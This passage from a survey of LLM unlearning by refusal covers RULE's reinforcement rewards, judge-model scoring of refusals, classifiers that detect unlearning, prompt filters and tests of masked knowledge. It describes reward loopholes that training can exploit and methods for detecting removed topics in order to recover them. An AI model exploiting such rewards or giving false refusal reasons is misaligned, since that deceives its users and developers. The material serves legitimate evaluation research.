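With JensUn++, no facts from the first three topics could be recovered. Three facts about Spears, the last topic in the sequence, could still be recovered, which was 3% of the total. Role-play prompts and questions in French or Spanish, which were absent from training, recovered no more. The model trained with PDU correctly answered slightly more questions about knowledge it was meant to keep, but it retained a third of the facts it was meant to forget.

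JensUn++ still loses most on the nearest tier, where the score fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. All the reported scores for this tier are multiples of 1/75, which suggests that it has 75 questions and that the drop amounts to four of them. On Ministral-3-3B, a model of similar size from another developer, the score fell from 38.7% to 29.3%, or seven questions. Peleg and colleagues single out this gap as the one that needs more research.

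Retain accuracy also can't reveal all over-refusal. The original Llama model got 56% of the nearest-tier questions wrong, and if the unlearned model now refuses some of those, its accuracy doesn't change. Those refusals may be an improvement, because they replace false answers, as they did in Ishibashi and Shimodaira's experiment. But a five-point drop in accuracy doesn't show how often, at most, the model refuses, so the refusals have to be counted directly.

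### RULE: learning the boundary from rewards

In the methods described so far, the developer chooses the exact reply the model should learn. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own replies, scores each one, and makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Zhang and colleagues apply this to unlearning in RULE (Reinforcement UnLEarning), which has two stages.

The first stage is a warm start that uses supervised refusal training on a small part of the forget set. A language model rewrites refusals from TOFU's pool of 100 to include the person's name, so "I'm not certain about that" becomes "I'm not certain about Stephen King". This stage is necessary because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces sometimes, and a normal model almost never refuses a question about a famous novelist.

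The second stage adds a boundary set, made up of questions that resemble forget-set questions but should still get an answer. To build it, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite forget-set questions to be about another well-known person, such as J.K. Rowling in place of Stephen King, while keeping the style, structure and length as close as possible. The model then writes several replies to each question from both sets, and a program scores them. For a reply $y$ to a question $x$, the reward is

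$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is a refusal}]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[y\text{ names the person}] & \text{if } x \text{ is in the forget set}\\[4pt]\beta\,\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is not a refusal}]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{ROUGE-L}(y,y^{\text{gold}})>\tau] & \text{if } x \text{ is in the boundary set}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both α and β are 0.5, so every reward is 0, 0.5 or 1. The reference answer $y^{\text{gold}}$ is what the original model would have said, so the second branch rewards the model for matching that answer, whether or not it is correct. The threshold τ sets how much of the answer the reply has to reproduce.

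Take the question of where Stephen King's family settled when he was 11, and three possible replies:

| Reply | Points for refusing | Points for naming him | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not familiar with Stephen King. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| I don't know. | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stephen King's family settled in Durham. | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third reply reveals what the model should withhold, yet it scores as much as a plain refusal, because the formula gives 1 − α, or 0.5, to any reply that names the person without refusing. The points for the name are meant to tie the refusal to a particular target, so that the model doesn't just learn to give a generic "I don't know". Giving those points only to refusals would serve the same purpose without rewarding leaks.

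The test for refusals can also misclassify replies, because it relies on a list of text patterns, such as "not" followed anywhere later by "familiar", or "didn't" followed by "have". The reply "Stephen King didn't have a settled home until Durham" fits the second pattern, so it would earn the full reward of 1 even though it isn't a refusal. A reply saying that Rowling didn't have an agent at first would count as a refusal of a boundary question and lose half a point. Zhang and colleagues report that the patterns agreed with human labels in over 95% of the replies they sampled, so such errors are probably rare at the start of training, but reinforcement learning tends to make replies that exploit them more common.

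### From rewards to updates

The main version of RULE turns rewards into training steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO compares the replies in a group with one another. If the model writes $k$ replies with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits how far a single update can change a reply's probability, and a small KL penalty keeps the model close to the warm-start version.

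If the group consists of the three replies in the table, the mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The first reply gets an advantage of 1.41, and the other two get −0.71 each. Training therefore makes the leak less likely, as it should, but it penalizes "I don't know" equally. The half point for leaks does little harm as long as the group contains a better reply.

It matters more when no reply in the group is a refusal. If every reply states the answer and mentions King, they all earn 0.5, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. If one reply gives both the answer and his name while the others give only the answer, that reply has the highest reward and becomes more likely. An untrained model would mostly give replies of these kinds.

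Zhang and colleagues tested what each part contributes by leaving it out. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, and both are based on ROUGE-L, so a low forget score mostly means that the model refuses:

| Version | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Warm start only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
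| Without the warm start | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| With an instruction to refuse instead of the warm start | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| Without the boundary set | 19.9 | 23.6 |

Without the warm start, the model stayed close to the original, as expected if most groups contained no refusals. The next version used a prompt to make the model refuse while writing its practice replies, but omitted the prompt from the training step. On both scores, this version did better than no preparation but worse than the warm start.

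When the researchers replaced the boundary questions with questions about an unrelated RWKU target, whose facts the model was supposed to keep, the retain score fell to 23.6. The model still saw questions it should answer, but apparently these weren't enough because they weren't matched to the ones it should refuse. Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as a collapse into universal refusal. That may not fully explain the result, because this version also got the lowest naturalness score in the paper, below even GA's gibberish, and a fluent refusal should score higher.

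The second stage is meant to correct the over-refusal left by the warm start, yet the table shows that the retain score fell during that stage, from 77.4 to 73.7. The paper doesn't dwell on this result. The score on direct questions about neighbouring knowledge hardly moved (71.6 and 71.3), while the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell from 83.2 to 76.2. The second stage did make the forgetting much broader without a further collapse. On fill-in-the-blank sentences about the target, for example, the warm start had only lowered the score from 85.6 to 77.1, and the second stage brought it down to 28.0.

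Refusals don't seem to have spread much beyond questions closely related to the target. RULE scored 54.8 on RWKU's test of general factual knowledge, compared with 53.7 for the original model. The losses were concentrated in closely related facts, which lie near the boundary between what the model should refuse and what it should answer.

It is unclear how much of this is due to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues report no version trained on the same boundary set with an ordinary supervised loss, so the matched questions may account for much of it. They offer a theorem that RULE makes fewer errors than supervised refusal training, but it compares upper limits on the two methods' errors, and a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee fewer errors. The supervised method in the theorem also gets no retain data, so that method's upper limit for wrongly refusing is the worst possible value.

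Each boundary question differs from its twin in the forget set mainly in the name, so the rule "refuse if the question mentions Stephen King" fits all the data. This rule is nearly right for RWKU, where the aim is to forget everything about a person. It would be wrong for a topic such as Spears's conservatorship, because the model should still answer questions about her albums. SUITE's nearest tier tests whether a model still answers such related questions, but Peleg and colleagues don't report results for RULE.

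### Is RULE Pareto optimal?

Zhang and colleagues claim in their title that RULE achieves "forget-retain Pareto optimality". A method is Pareto optimal if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. The other methods in their main comparison scored as follows:

| Version | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GA with retain data | 68.8 | 81.4 |
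| SimNPO with retain data | 47.0 | 79.5 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 |
| RULE with PPO | 27.4 | 73.9 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 64.2 |

PPO and Reinforce++ are alternative reinforcement learning algorithms. Every version in this table is Pareto optimal except RULE with GRPO, which the PPO version beats slightly on both scores. GA is Pareto optimal even though it forgot very little, because no other unlearned version retained as much. Its retain score is high mostly because training changed the model so little, since the researchers used a very low learning rate, about a seventh of the one for RULE's warm start. Eight of the paper's 13 unlearned versions are Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality alone is weak evidence in RULE's favor.

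RULE with GRPO forgot 12.4 points more than SimNPO and retained 2.8 points less, a trade many developers would accept. But RULE retained 13.9 points less than the original model, and a developer who can't tolerate that loss would have to choose another method and accept weaker forgetting.

The paper also compares methods over the whole course of training by measuring the area under each method's trade-off curve, counting only the points where the retain score is above a threshold. RULE has the largest area at every threshold from 40 to 70, but the range in which the other methods retain more starts just above 70. The paper reports that GA and SimNPO have no area once the threshold reaches 60, which is hard to reconcile with their final retain scores of 79.8 and 76.5 without retain data.

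In the preprint's abstract, RULE leads by up to 17.5% in forgetting and 16.3% in naturalness. The abstract that Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 gives 17.4% for forgetting. These leads are measured in points on a 100-point scale, and no single version of RULE achieved both. The Reinforce++ version achieved the lead in forgetting, with a retain score of only 64.2, and the GRPO version achieved the lead in naturalness.

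A second set of results, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, doesn't add much. RULE had a forget score of 33.9 and a retain score of 68.9, both worse than on Llama 3. The figures for the original model, the other methods and the warm start all match those for Llama 3 to the last decimal, which wouldn't happen with two different models. They were probably copied, so they can't serve as a comparison for RULE's scores on Llama 3.1.

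### Replaying the hard questions

GRPO learns nothing from a question once all replies to it earn the same reward. *Replay What Matters*, which shares some authors with RULE, builds on the observation that this happens early for easy questions, while replies to other questions earn low rewards throughout training. RULE continues to devote computing time to both kinds of question and uses each reply only once.

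The paper's method, ReRULE, keeps a store of difficult cases. Early in the second stage, it saves every group of replies whose average reward is below a threshold, normally 0.4. Later, it adds an extra update on stored groups to each regular update. This is called off-policy training. An earlier version of the model wrote the stored replies, so ReRULE weights each one by how likely the current model is to write it, relative to the version that did.

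A stored group is useful only if its replies earned different rewards. If they all earned zero, their advantages are also zero, and replaying them changes nothing. The gains must therefore come from groups in which the model occasionally got something right.

On RWKU, the gains were small. The forget score improved from 27.7 to 24.2 and the retain score from 73.7 to 74.1, but the replies became less natural. On TOFU's two-author split, forget quality was 0.165 with or without replay, and model utility was slightly lower with it (0.608 against 0.615). The researchers had expected little improvement there, since TOFU has fewer hard questions.

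The most prominent result is on MUSE's Harry Potter books, where ReRULE raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2 with equally thorough forgetting. But the 46.3 comes from the ReRULE paper's own run of RULE. Zhang and colleagues had reported 55.6 for RULE on the same benchmark, with the same Llama-2-7B model and the same small share of the training data. Replay's gain over that figure is 0.6 points. Replay may make a good result more reliable rather than better, but one run of each method isn't enough to tell.

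A control experiment supports the idea behind the method. When the researchers filled the store with random groups instead of difficult ones, the retain score was 46.3 again, so extra updates alone didn't help. Raising the threshold to 0.6 or 1.0, which lets in easier groups, gave retain scores of 52.3 and 53.7. The method made training slightly longer, at 7.1 hours instead of 6.8 on the Harry Potter books and 22.3 hours instead of 21.2 on RWKU.

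The hard questions suggest why the boundary is difficult to learn on this benchmark. In the examples in *Replay What Matters*, the model should refuse to say how long Snape has been teaching at Hogwarts but still name the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally. Both questions are about the same books, and nothing in their names, topic or form distinguishes the one to refuse.

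## What makes a refusal natural

Papers on unlearning often call a good refusal "natural", but the word covers several aims, and a reply can meet one and fail another. Even a model that refuses exactly the right questions may drift into nonsense after the first word, give the user a false reason, or make it obvious who asked for removal.

### Three meanings of the word

In most studies, a natural reply is fluent and relevant to the question. "I'm not familiar with Carmen Montenegro" meets this standard, but a reply that repeats one word to the end doesn't. Relevance can also require the model to answer part of a question. In *CUSE*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model shown a picture of someone whose identity it should forget. The model should withhold the name but still describe the person's clothing, actions and surroundings. A flat "I can't help with that" would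 be fluent but too broad. In their preliminary analysis, only about 20% of the tokens in the model's replies depended strongly on the information to be forgotten.

Peleg and colleagues want the model to respond as it would to a question about something it never learned. The three models they tested declined questions about non-existent facts in different words. Llama replied that it was "unable to verify this information", Ministral replied "I can't assist with that", and Qwen replied "I cannot answer this question". A refusal in Llama's words would therefore be unnatural for Qwen. The final targets have "Unfortunately," added to the front, so they are not quite what the models would have generated.

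For researchers who treat retraining as the ideal, a reply is natural if nobody could tell it apart from the reply of a model retrained without the data. On TOFU, this standard conflicts with refusal. Suppose a developer unlearns ten of the 200 invented authors, including Carmen Montenegro, and asks the model what genre she writes in. A model retrained without those ten was still trained to answer 3,800 questions about the other 190, so it will probably name a genre rather than refuse.

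| Reply | Fluent and relevant? | What the model says about unknown authors? | What a retrained model says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not familiar with Carmen Montenegro. | Yes | Depends on the model | Probably not |
| She mostly writes romance. | Yes | Depends on the model | Probably |
| Antwort | No | No | No |

A perfect refusal therefore fails the comparison with a retrained model, while a made-up genre passes. The middle column depends on whether earlier training taught the model to say when it doesn't know an answer. Llama-2-7B's word-overlap scores before training on TOFU suggest that it mostly guessed, so a guess would be natural for that model. Llama-3.2-3B declined to name the currency of an invented country, so a refusal would be natural for it.

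Each meaning also needs its own test. A judge can rate fluency from the reply alone. Forget quality compares a model with a retrained one, but it uses the probabilities of prepared answers, not the replies that users would see. To test whether refusals are in character, a developer could collect the model's replies to forget-set questions and to questions about people who don't exist, then check whether a classifier can tell the two groups apart.

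### What a refusal claims

Refusals also differ in the reason they give. Most of them claim ignorance, inability or a policy.

| Claim | Example | When it is true | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | I don't know that. | The model can't produce the answer | Asking this model again won't help |
| Inability | I am unable to verify this. | The model has no means of checking facts | Nothing about whether the model has an answer |
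| Policy | I can't discuss this for copyright reasons. | The developer has such a rule, for that reason | The model is withholding something, so another source may help |

A claim of ignorance about a subject targeted for unlearning is true only if training has removed the knowledge, and a refusal alone doesn't establish that. How much the claim reveals depends on the subject. A model has no information about most private individuals, so a claim of ignorance about one of them attracts no attention. The same claim about Stephen King is much harder to believe, especially if the model answers questions about J.K. Rowling.

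"I am unable to verify this" is true of any question put to a model that can't look things up, including those it still answers and those it answered before unlearning, so it doesn't explain why the model declines a particular question. The response reveals little about the removal, but it also leaves the user unsure whether to rephrase the question or give up. "I can't assist with that" is vaguer still, because it could mean that the model lacks the answer or that it has been instructed not to give it.

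A policy claim can be true even if the knowledge remains in the model's weights. It is also the most useful to users, who can then look elsewhere or dispute the rule. However, it reveals that a restriction exists. This is harmless for a novel whose publisher has objected publicly, but citing a person's privacy request discloses that they made one.

Published baselines don't always match the claim to the case. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give examples of the refusals they used for three tasks:

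- For TOFU's authors, the refusals claim ignorance, as in "I'm unfamiliar with that topic".
- For the Harry Potter books, they cite the law, as in "my ability to generate content is limited by copyright laws".
- For PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful requests and replies, three of the four examples also cite copyright, and the fourth cites unspecified legal constraints.

The copyright reason suits the Harry Potter task, in which the model has to continue passages from the books, but it would be a doubtful reason for refusing to name Harry's best friends. For harmful requests it is false, and it suggests that the model withholds dangerous advice only because it lacks a licence. Feng and colleagues were studying why some examples are harder to unlearn than others, so the wording of the refusals mattered little to their results. But a deployed model trained on the same list would give its users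 the false reason.

### Scoring naturalness with a judge model

Zhang and colleagues score naturalness by having a language model judge each reply to a forget-set question. The judge learns from its instructions that the model may not answer questions about Stephen King, then rates the reply from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness and gives a brief reason for each rating. The instructions include examples, based on a question about the title of King's first published novel:

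| Rating | Readability | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A fluent sentence naming *Carrie* | "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" | *Carrie*, published in 1974 |
| 3 | "Stephen King first book. 1974. Carrie maybe?" | Declines, but adds that he is a famous author | *On Writing*, published in 1974 |
| 1 | "GuidIdGuidIdGuidId…" | "I don't know" or "I'm happy to help!" | King never wrote a book |

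Helpfulness has an unusual meaning here, because the definition tells the judge to consider whether the reply leaks information about the target. The paper's scored examples confirm that it does. They concern the question of where King's family settled when he was 11:

| Version | Reply | Readability | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Durham, New Hampshire | 5 | 1 | 5 |
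| RULE | I'm not familiar with Stephen King. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SimNPO | CONSEQUENTIAL, MASSACHUSETT | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| NPO | "11 years old?", repeated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original model gets the lowest rating for helpfulness because it answered the question.

The helpfulness ratings favor RULE, whose training rewards refusals that name the person. The rubric gives "I don't know" a 1 and a refusal that names King a 5, although neither gives the user any information about him. The truthfulness ratings are also unreliable. King's family moved to Durham, Maine, not New Hampshire, so the original model's answer was wrong, but it still received a 5. "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" also received a 5, although the model had held much information about him and may still hold it.

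RULE defines a refusal differently in training and in evaluation. The evaluation rubric's model answer appeals to a policy, while most of the text patterns used to detect refusals in training match statements of ignorance or inability. None of the published patterns matches "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King". In training, this reply would earn half a point for naming King and nothing for refusing.

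Zhang and colleagues report the average ratings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU on a scale up to 100:

| Version | Readability | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 26.4 | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 33.2 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| NPO | 39.9 | 25.9 | 36.3 | 34.0 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 92.1 | 56.6 | 69.6 | 72.8 |
| Supervised refusal (RULE's warm start) | 90.7 | 34.8 | 94.8 | 73.4 |
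| RULE with GRPO | 99.6 | 71.9 | 95.7 | 89.1 |

The paper doesn't explain how ratings from 1 to 5 become scores out of 100, but multiplying by 20 fits the numbers. A fluent leak rated 5, 1 and 5 then scores 73.3 overall. The original model's 70.6 is close to that, as expected from a model that answers almost every question. A generic "I don't know" would also score 73.3 if the judge gave it full marks for readability and truthfulness, so the overall score can't distinguish the most common refusal from a leak.

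This makes it hard to tell how much better RULE's refusals are than those from supervised training. RULE's overall lead is 15.7 points, and about four fifths of that comes from helpfulness. The supervised version scored low on helpfulness, probably because it still answered many of the questions. Its forget score was 57.1, compared with RULE's 27.7. Both versions learned refusals that name the person, so the lead mostly reflects that RULE refuses more often, which the forget score already measures. A fairer comparison of wording would score only the replies in which each model refused.

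The readability column is more informative about fluency. Adding a KL retain loss to NPO raised readability from 39.9 to 92.1 without any refusal target. Truthfulness rose only to 69.6, well below the original model's score, so many of the fluent replies were probably false. With the same retain loss, gradient ascent's readability fell further, to 39.7.

On MUSE's Harry Potter books, even the readability score is hard to trust. Gradient ascent reduced Llama-2-7B's score on retain questions to zero, which usually means that a model has collapsed, yet the judge gave its replies 94.0 for readability. All ten unlearned versions scored between 93.8 and 96.6, so the judge barely distinguished between them. Ding and colleagues also report a naturalness score, and their method's 4.64 was the highest among the methods they compared. Scores from different papers are hard to compare when each paper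 uses its own judge and rubric.

### Gibberish despite a refusal target

Peleg and colleagues measure something narrower, the share of replies to forget-set questions that a judge model considers gibberish. They also ran a user study to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. These are the percentages after two models had unlearned SUITE's four topics one after another:

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3-3B |
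|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GradDiff | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| PDU | 79.6 | 58.0 |
| JensUn | 77.2 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 12.8 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 0.0 |

JensUn also trains a refusal, but its rate is close to that of the suppression methods GradDiff and PDU, so training toward a refusal doesn't guarantee a clean reply. Part of the problem is the target, since a judge could reasonably call "No idea No idea No" gibberish even when the model follows the target perfectly. The model also strays from the target easily, as it did when it mentioned the band No Doubt.

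JensUn++ changed the refusal text, the token weights and the starting points for the refusal together, so the comparison doesn't show which change eliminated the gibberish. The method also trains the model to answer normally right after a refusal. Up to two short question-answer pairs precede each training question, and when the model should answer that question, the pairs can include a forget-set question and its refusal.

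NPO's replies can be unacceptable despite its fairly low rates. Its reply to a question about Britney Spears was short, readable and damaging to her, and it would pass a gibberish test. Even when a model refuses cleanly, unlearning can also change how it writes about things unrelated to the forgotten topic. Peleg and colleagues measured how varied the word sequences were in replies to 500 general requests, with a higher score meaning less repetition. Llama scored 752 before unlearning, 728 after JensUn++, 689 after JensUn and 600 after NPO. On Ministral, JensUn++ lowered the score from 801 to 707, almost as much as NPO, which lowered it to 704.

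### Telling from replies that a model has unlearned

Such differences matter if the developer wants to keep the unlearning secret. Zhang and colleagues argue that strange replies can reveal that unlearning took place and encourage attempts to extract the missing information. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a classifier can detect unlearning from a model's replies.

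The researchers used NPO and the activation-steering method RMU to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from four models. They then put the same questions to the original and unlearned versions of each model and trained a classifier to tell from a single reply which version had written it. Half of the 5,800 training questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU, which is unrelated to the unlearning. They tested the classifier on 355 new questions each from WMDP, MMLU and UltraChat, a collection of general chat prompts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

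| Model | RMU, WMDP questions | RMU, MMLU questions | RMU, UltraChat prompts | NPO, lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.9% |

On questions about the forgotten topic, both methods were easy to detect. On unrelated questions, NPO was still obvious, while RMU ranged from undetectable on Zephyr to fairly obvious on Yi. Classifiers that saw only text were over 90% accurate on unrelated prompts for NPO but for just one of the eight RMU results, although the paper's abstract claims over 90% accuracy even on unrelated inputs. A classifier given the model's final activations detected RMU at least 98.3% of the time, but an outsider can get those activations only if the model's weights are public.

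Chen and colleagues also conclude that larger models are easier to detect. The evidence is weak, because the four models come from different developers and Qwen2.5-14B was slightly harder to detect on unrelated prompts than the smaller Llama.

NPO's near-perfect detection rates partly reflect how badly these runs damaged the models. Yi-34B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 72.4% to 41.5%, and in one example it answered an unrelated question with a string of placeholder tokens. A less damaging run might be harder to detect. RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by at most four points on any model.

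A classifier with modest accuracy on single replies can still be enough for an outsider who asks many questions. If it is right 67.6% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 replies is right about 97% of the time. But the outsider first needs examples to train the classifier on. When Chen and colleagues trained it only on replies to WMDP questions, its accuracy on unrelated prompts fell to between 52% and 61% for the three models they report, so it needed training on unrelated replies from both versions.

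They then tried to identify the forgotten topic. They could tell prompts about the forgotten domain from other prompts with over 70% accuracy, using statistics such as how evenly an unlearned model spreads its next-token probabilities. This would help an attacker decide where to focus when trying to recover the knowledge.

### Is a refusal easier to notice?

Chen and colleagues tested only NPO and RMU, so their accuracies don't directly apply to models that learned to refuse. On forget-set questions, such a model would probably be very easy to tell from its original version, because it gives a stock sentence where the original gives an answer, and a classifier only has to recognize that sentence. The forgotten topic would also be easy to find, because the model would refuse questions about it.

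Most outsiders, however, can't query the original version, so they have to judge whether a refusal looks odd in itself. That depends more on the subject than on the wording. If a model regularly says it doesn't know obscure people, one more such reply doesn't reveal that anything was removed, and it is less conspicuous than gibberish. Maini and colleagues had this kind of private individual in mind. Any refusal about a famous person stands out, because the model answers questions about comparable people. A developer could hide the removal by making the model refuse questions about similar people too, but that would be deliberate over-refusal.

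Wording matters most when a model uses one sentence to refuse removed topics and another for things it never knew. JensUn++ may create this difference, since Llama's own refusal begins "I am unable" and the trained one begins "Unfortunately, I am unable". If the model keeps both wordings, anyone can compare its reply about an invented country with its reply about the Challenger disaster and see which topic was removed. If training changes all of its refusals to the new wording, the difference disappears. A varied pool of refusals, like TOFU's 100 phrasings, would make the difference harder to spot, but if the model otherwise never refuses, any refusal would still reveal a removed topic.

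A fixed refusal has an advantage over a guess or a garbled answer because it contains no trace of the model's original answer. The SimNPO model's reply about King's family still had the form of a town and a state, and Li and colleagues' NPO model paraphrased the original fact.

Refusal training may also leave traces in replies to unrelated questions. RULE raised Llama 3's score on RWKU's general truthfulness test from 36.4 to 50.5, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a greater willingness to decline unfamiliar questions. This change may well be an improvement, but a classifier could also detect it. Running the classifier from *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* on refusal-trained models would show how detectable such changes are. The test would need a control model with some harmless extra fine-tuning, because a classifier that separates an unlearned model from its original may only be detecting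 the extra training.

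## Refusing an answer and no longer knowing it

A common objection to refusal training is that it only teaches a model to keep quiet. In steps, the objection runs:

1. Refusal training changes what a model says.
2. A model can keep knowledge that it doesn't state.
3. Unlearning means removing knowledge.
4. Refusal training is therefore not unlearning.

Refusal training changes what a model says by changing its weights, so it could also weaken the model's underlying knowledge. Anyone who objects that refusal-trained models keep the knowledge therefore has to show that they do, since showing that they could isn't enough. The answer may differ from one training loss to another.

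Whether unlearning requires removing knowledge depends partly on how it is defined. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that it does, and use "obfuscation" for methods that add false facts to obscure a true one. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, prefer a wider term, "behavioral unlearning", which covers anything that stops a model from giving out flagged information. Under this definition, methods that change the weights are a special case.

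### A filter in front of an unchanged model

Suppose a developer leaves a model unchanged but puts a small program in front of it that replies "I don't know" to any question about Stephen King. Users get the same refusals as they would from a refusal-trained model, but the model retains all its knowledge of King, so refusing is not enough for unlearning.

CURaTE is a real system of this kind. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Bae and colleagues train the model in advance on pairs of questions to give paraphrases similar embeddings and questions that look alike but differ in meaning dissimilar ones. When a removal request arrives, the system stores its embedding. It then compares each user's prompt with all the stored requests, and if the similarity to the closest one exceeds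 a threshold, it returns a refusal picked from a list of refusals. Otherwise the language model answers as usual.

Bae and colleagues tested the system on TOFU with three successive rounds of removal requests, using paraphrased forget-set questions. After the last round, the ROUGE-L scores for Llama-2-7B-chat were:

| Version | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set | Look-alike questions | Real authors | World facts |
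|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.509 | 0.973 | 0.599 | 0.940 | 0.913 |
| Supervised refusal training | 0.181 | 0.860 | 0.570 | 0.897 | 0.877 |
| NPO | 0.065 | 0.815 | 0.593 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| CURaTE | 0.043 | 0.961 | 0.597 | 0.940 | 0.913 |

The filter did better than refusal training and NPO on every measure, although the model behind it hadn't changed. Good results on these measures are therefore no evidence that a method has removed knowledge. On a benchmark of real people, the filter also processed a round of requests in 0.04 seconds, compared with about three minutes for supervised refusal training, and added only 0.01 seconds to each user's question.

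Across four benchmarks, the filter caught 93% of the questions it should have refused, and about one in ten of its refusals was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score on look-alike questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59 by the last round. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully tested attempts to get around the filter, or how it handles thousands or millions of requests. The system also has to keep a record, stored as embeddings, of everything people have asked it to forget.

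One advantage of refusal training over such a filter is that the refusals are part of the weights. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, but the trained refusals remain in the model. Trained refusals can also start in the middle of a reply. JensUn++ trains a model to break off after it has begun to answer, whereas CURaTE decides from the prompt alone.

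Some refusal losses, such as DPO with refusals, also lower the probability of the original answer, which a filter never does. Yuan and colleagues found that the plain supervised loss hardly changes this probability, so training with it may do little more than store a filter in the model's weights.

### Making the model pick an answer

To find out what a refusing model still knows, researchers have to ask in a way that makes refusing difficult. Sun and colleagues do this with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They count a fact as unlearned if the model is as uncertain about it as a model that never saw it in training. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer:

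$$H=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the model gives to option $c$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to one. With two options, the entropy is 0.10 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if the probabilities are equal. With five options, the maximum is 1.61.

One of their targets is Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau in northern Germany. The open question asks where he was born. The yes-or-no questions ask whether he was born in Rantzau and whether he was born in Geneva, and the multiple-choice question lists Rantzau among false options. If a model tries to refuse a yes-or-no question, the prompt requires it to answer yes or no.

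Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to forget ten people, two at a time. WHP+, derived from Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name substituted in. DF-MCQ, Sun and colleagues' own method, trains the model to spread its choices evenly over multiple-choice options.

| Version | Open questions refused | True statements answered "yes" (entropy) | Multiple-choice accuracy (entropy) |
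|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 100% (0.09) | 74.3% (0.18) |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 100% (0.43) | 36.7% (1.10) |
| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 77.6% (0.65) | 18.9% (1.61) |
| Pure guessing | | 50% (0.69) | 20% (1.61) |

WHP+ usually answers open questions wrongly, but when given options, it picks the right one almost twice as often as it would by guessing. For one pair of people, its accuracy rose from 48.7% before unlearning to 71.8% after. It answered "yes" to every true statement but also to every false statement about the same people, so its perfect score on the true ones is misleading. A yes-or-no test needs false statements as a control.

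After DF-MCQ, the model comes close to guessing on both multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The multiple-choice result is less impressive because the model was trained on questions of the same form. On the yes-or-no questions, which are a more independent test, it answered "yes" to 78% of the true statements and to between 58% and 66% of the false ones. The gap may be a trace of the old knowledge, but with only 23 true statements it could also be due to chance.

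A model that had never been trained on any text about Wilhelm Wattenbach would still favor a German birthplace for him because his name is German. Sun and colleagues mention such clues themselves. A model that gives every option the same probability is therefore probably less certain than a retrained model would be, so perfect uncertainty isn't quite the right target either.

Sun and colleagues treat refusal as a sign of unlearning, reasoning that a well-behaved model declines questions it can't answer. Their experiment can't test that assumption because none of its models learned to refuse from refusal targets.

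### High refusal, high accuracy

Gu and colleagues tested a refusal-trained Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. They combined supervised refusal training with Yuan and colleagues' answer-preservation loss, a method they call IDK+AP. The trained model refused open-ended questions far more often than the original, but its accuracy stayed high when the same knowledge was tested in multiple-choice form. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge, in contrast to honest ignorance.

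The paper also gives figures for a second model, which it labels Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another. The researchers asked the model each question and, if it refused, followed up with "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The last column below is the rejection rate after two rounds (RR2R), which is the refusal rate times the share of refusals that hold.

| Version | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open questions refused | Refusals that held | RR2R |
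|---|---|---|---|---|
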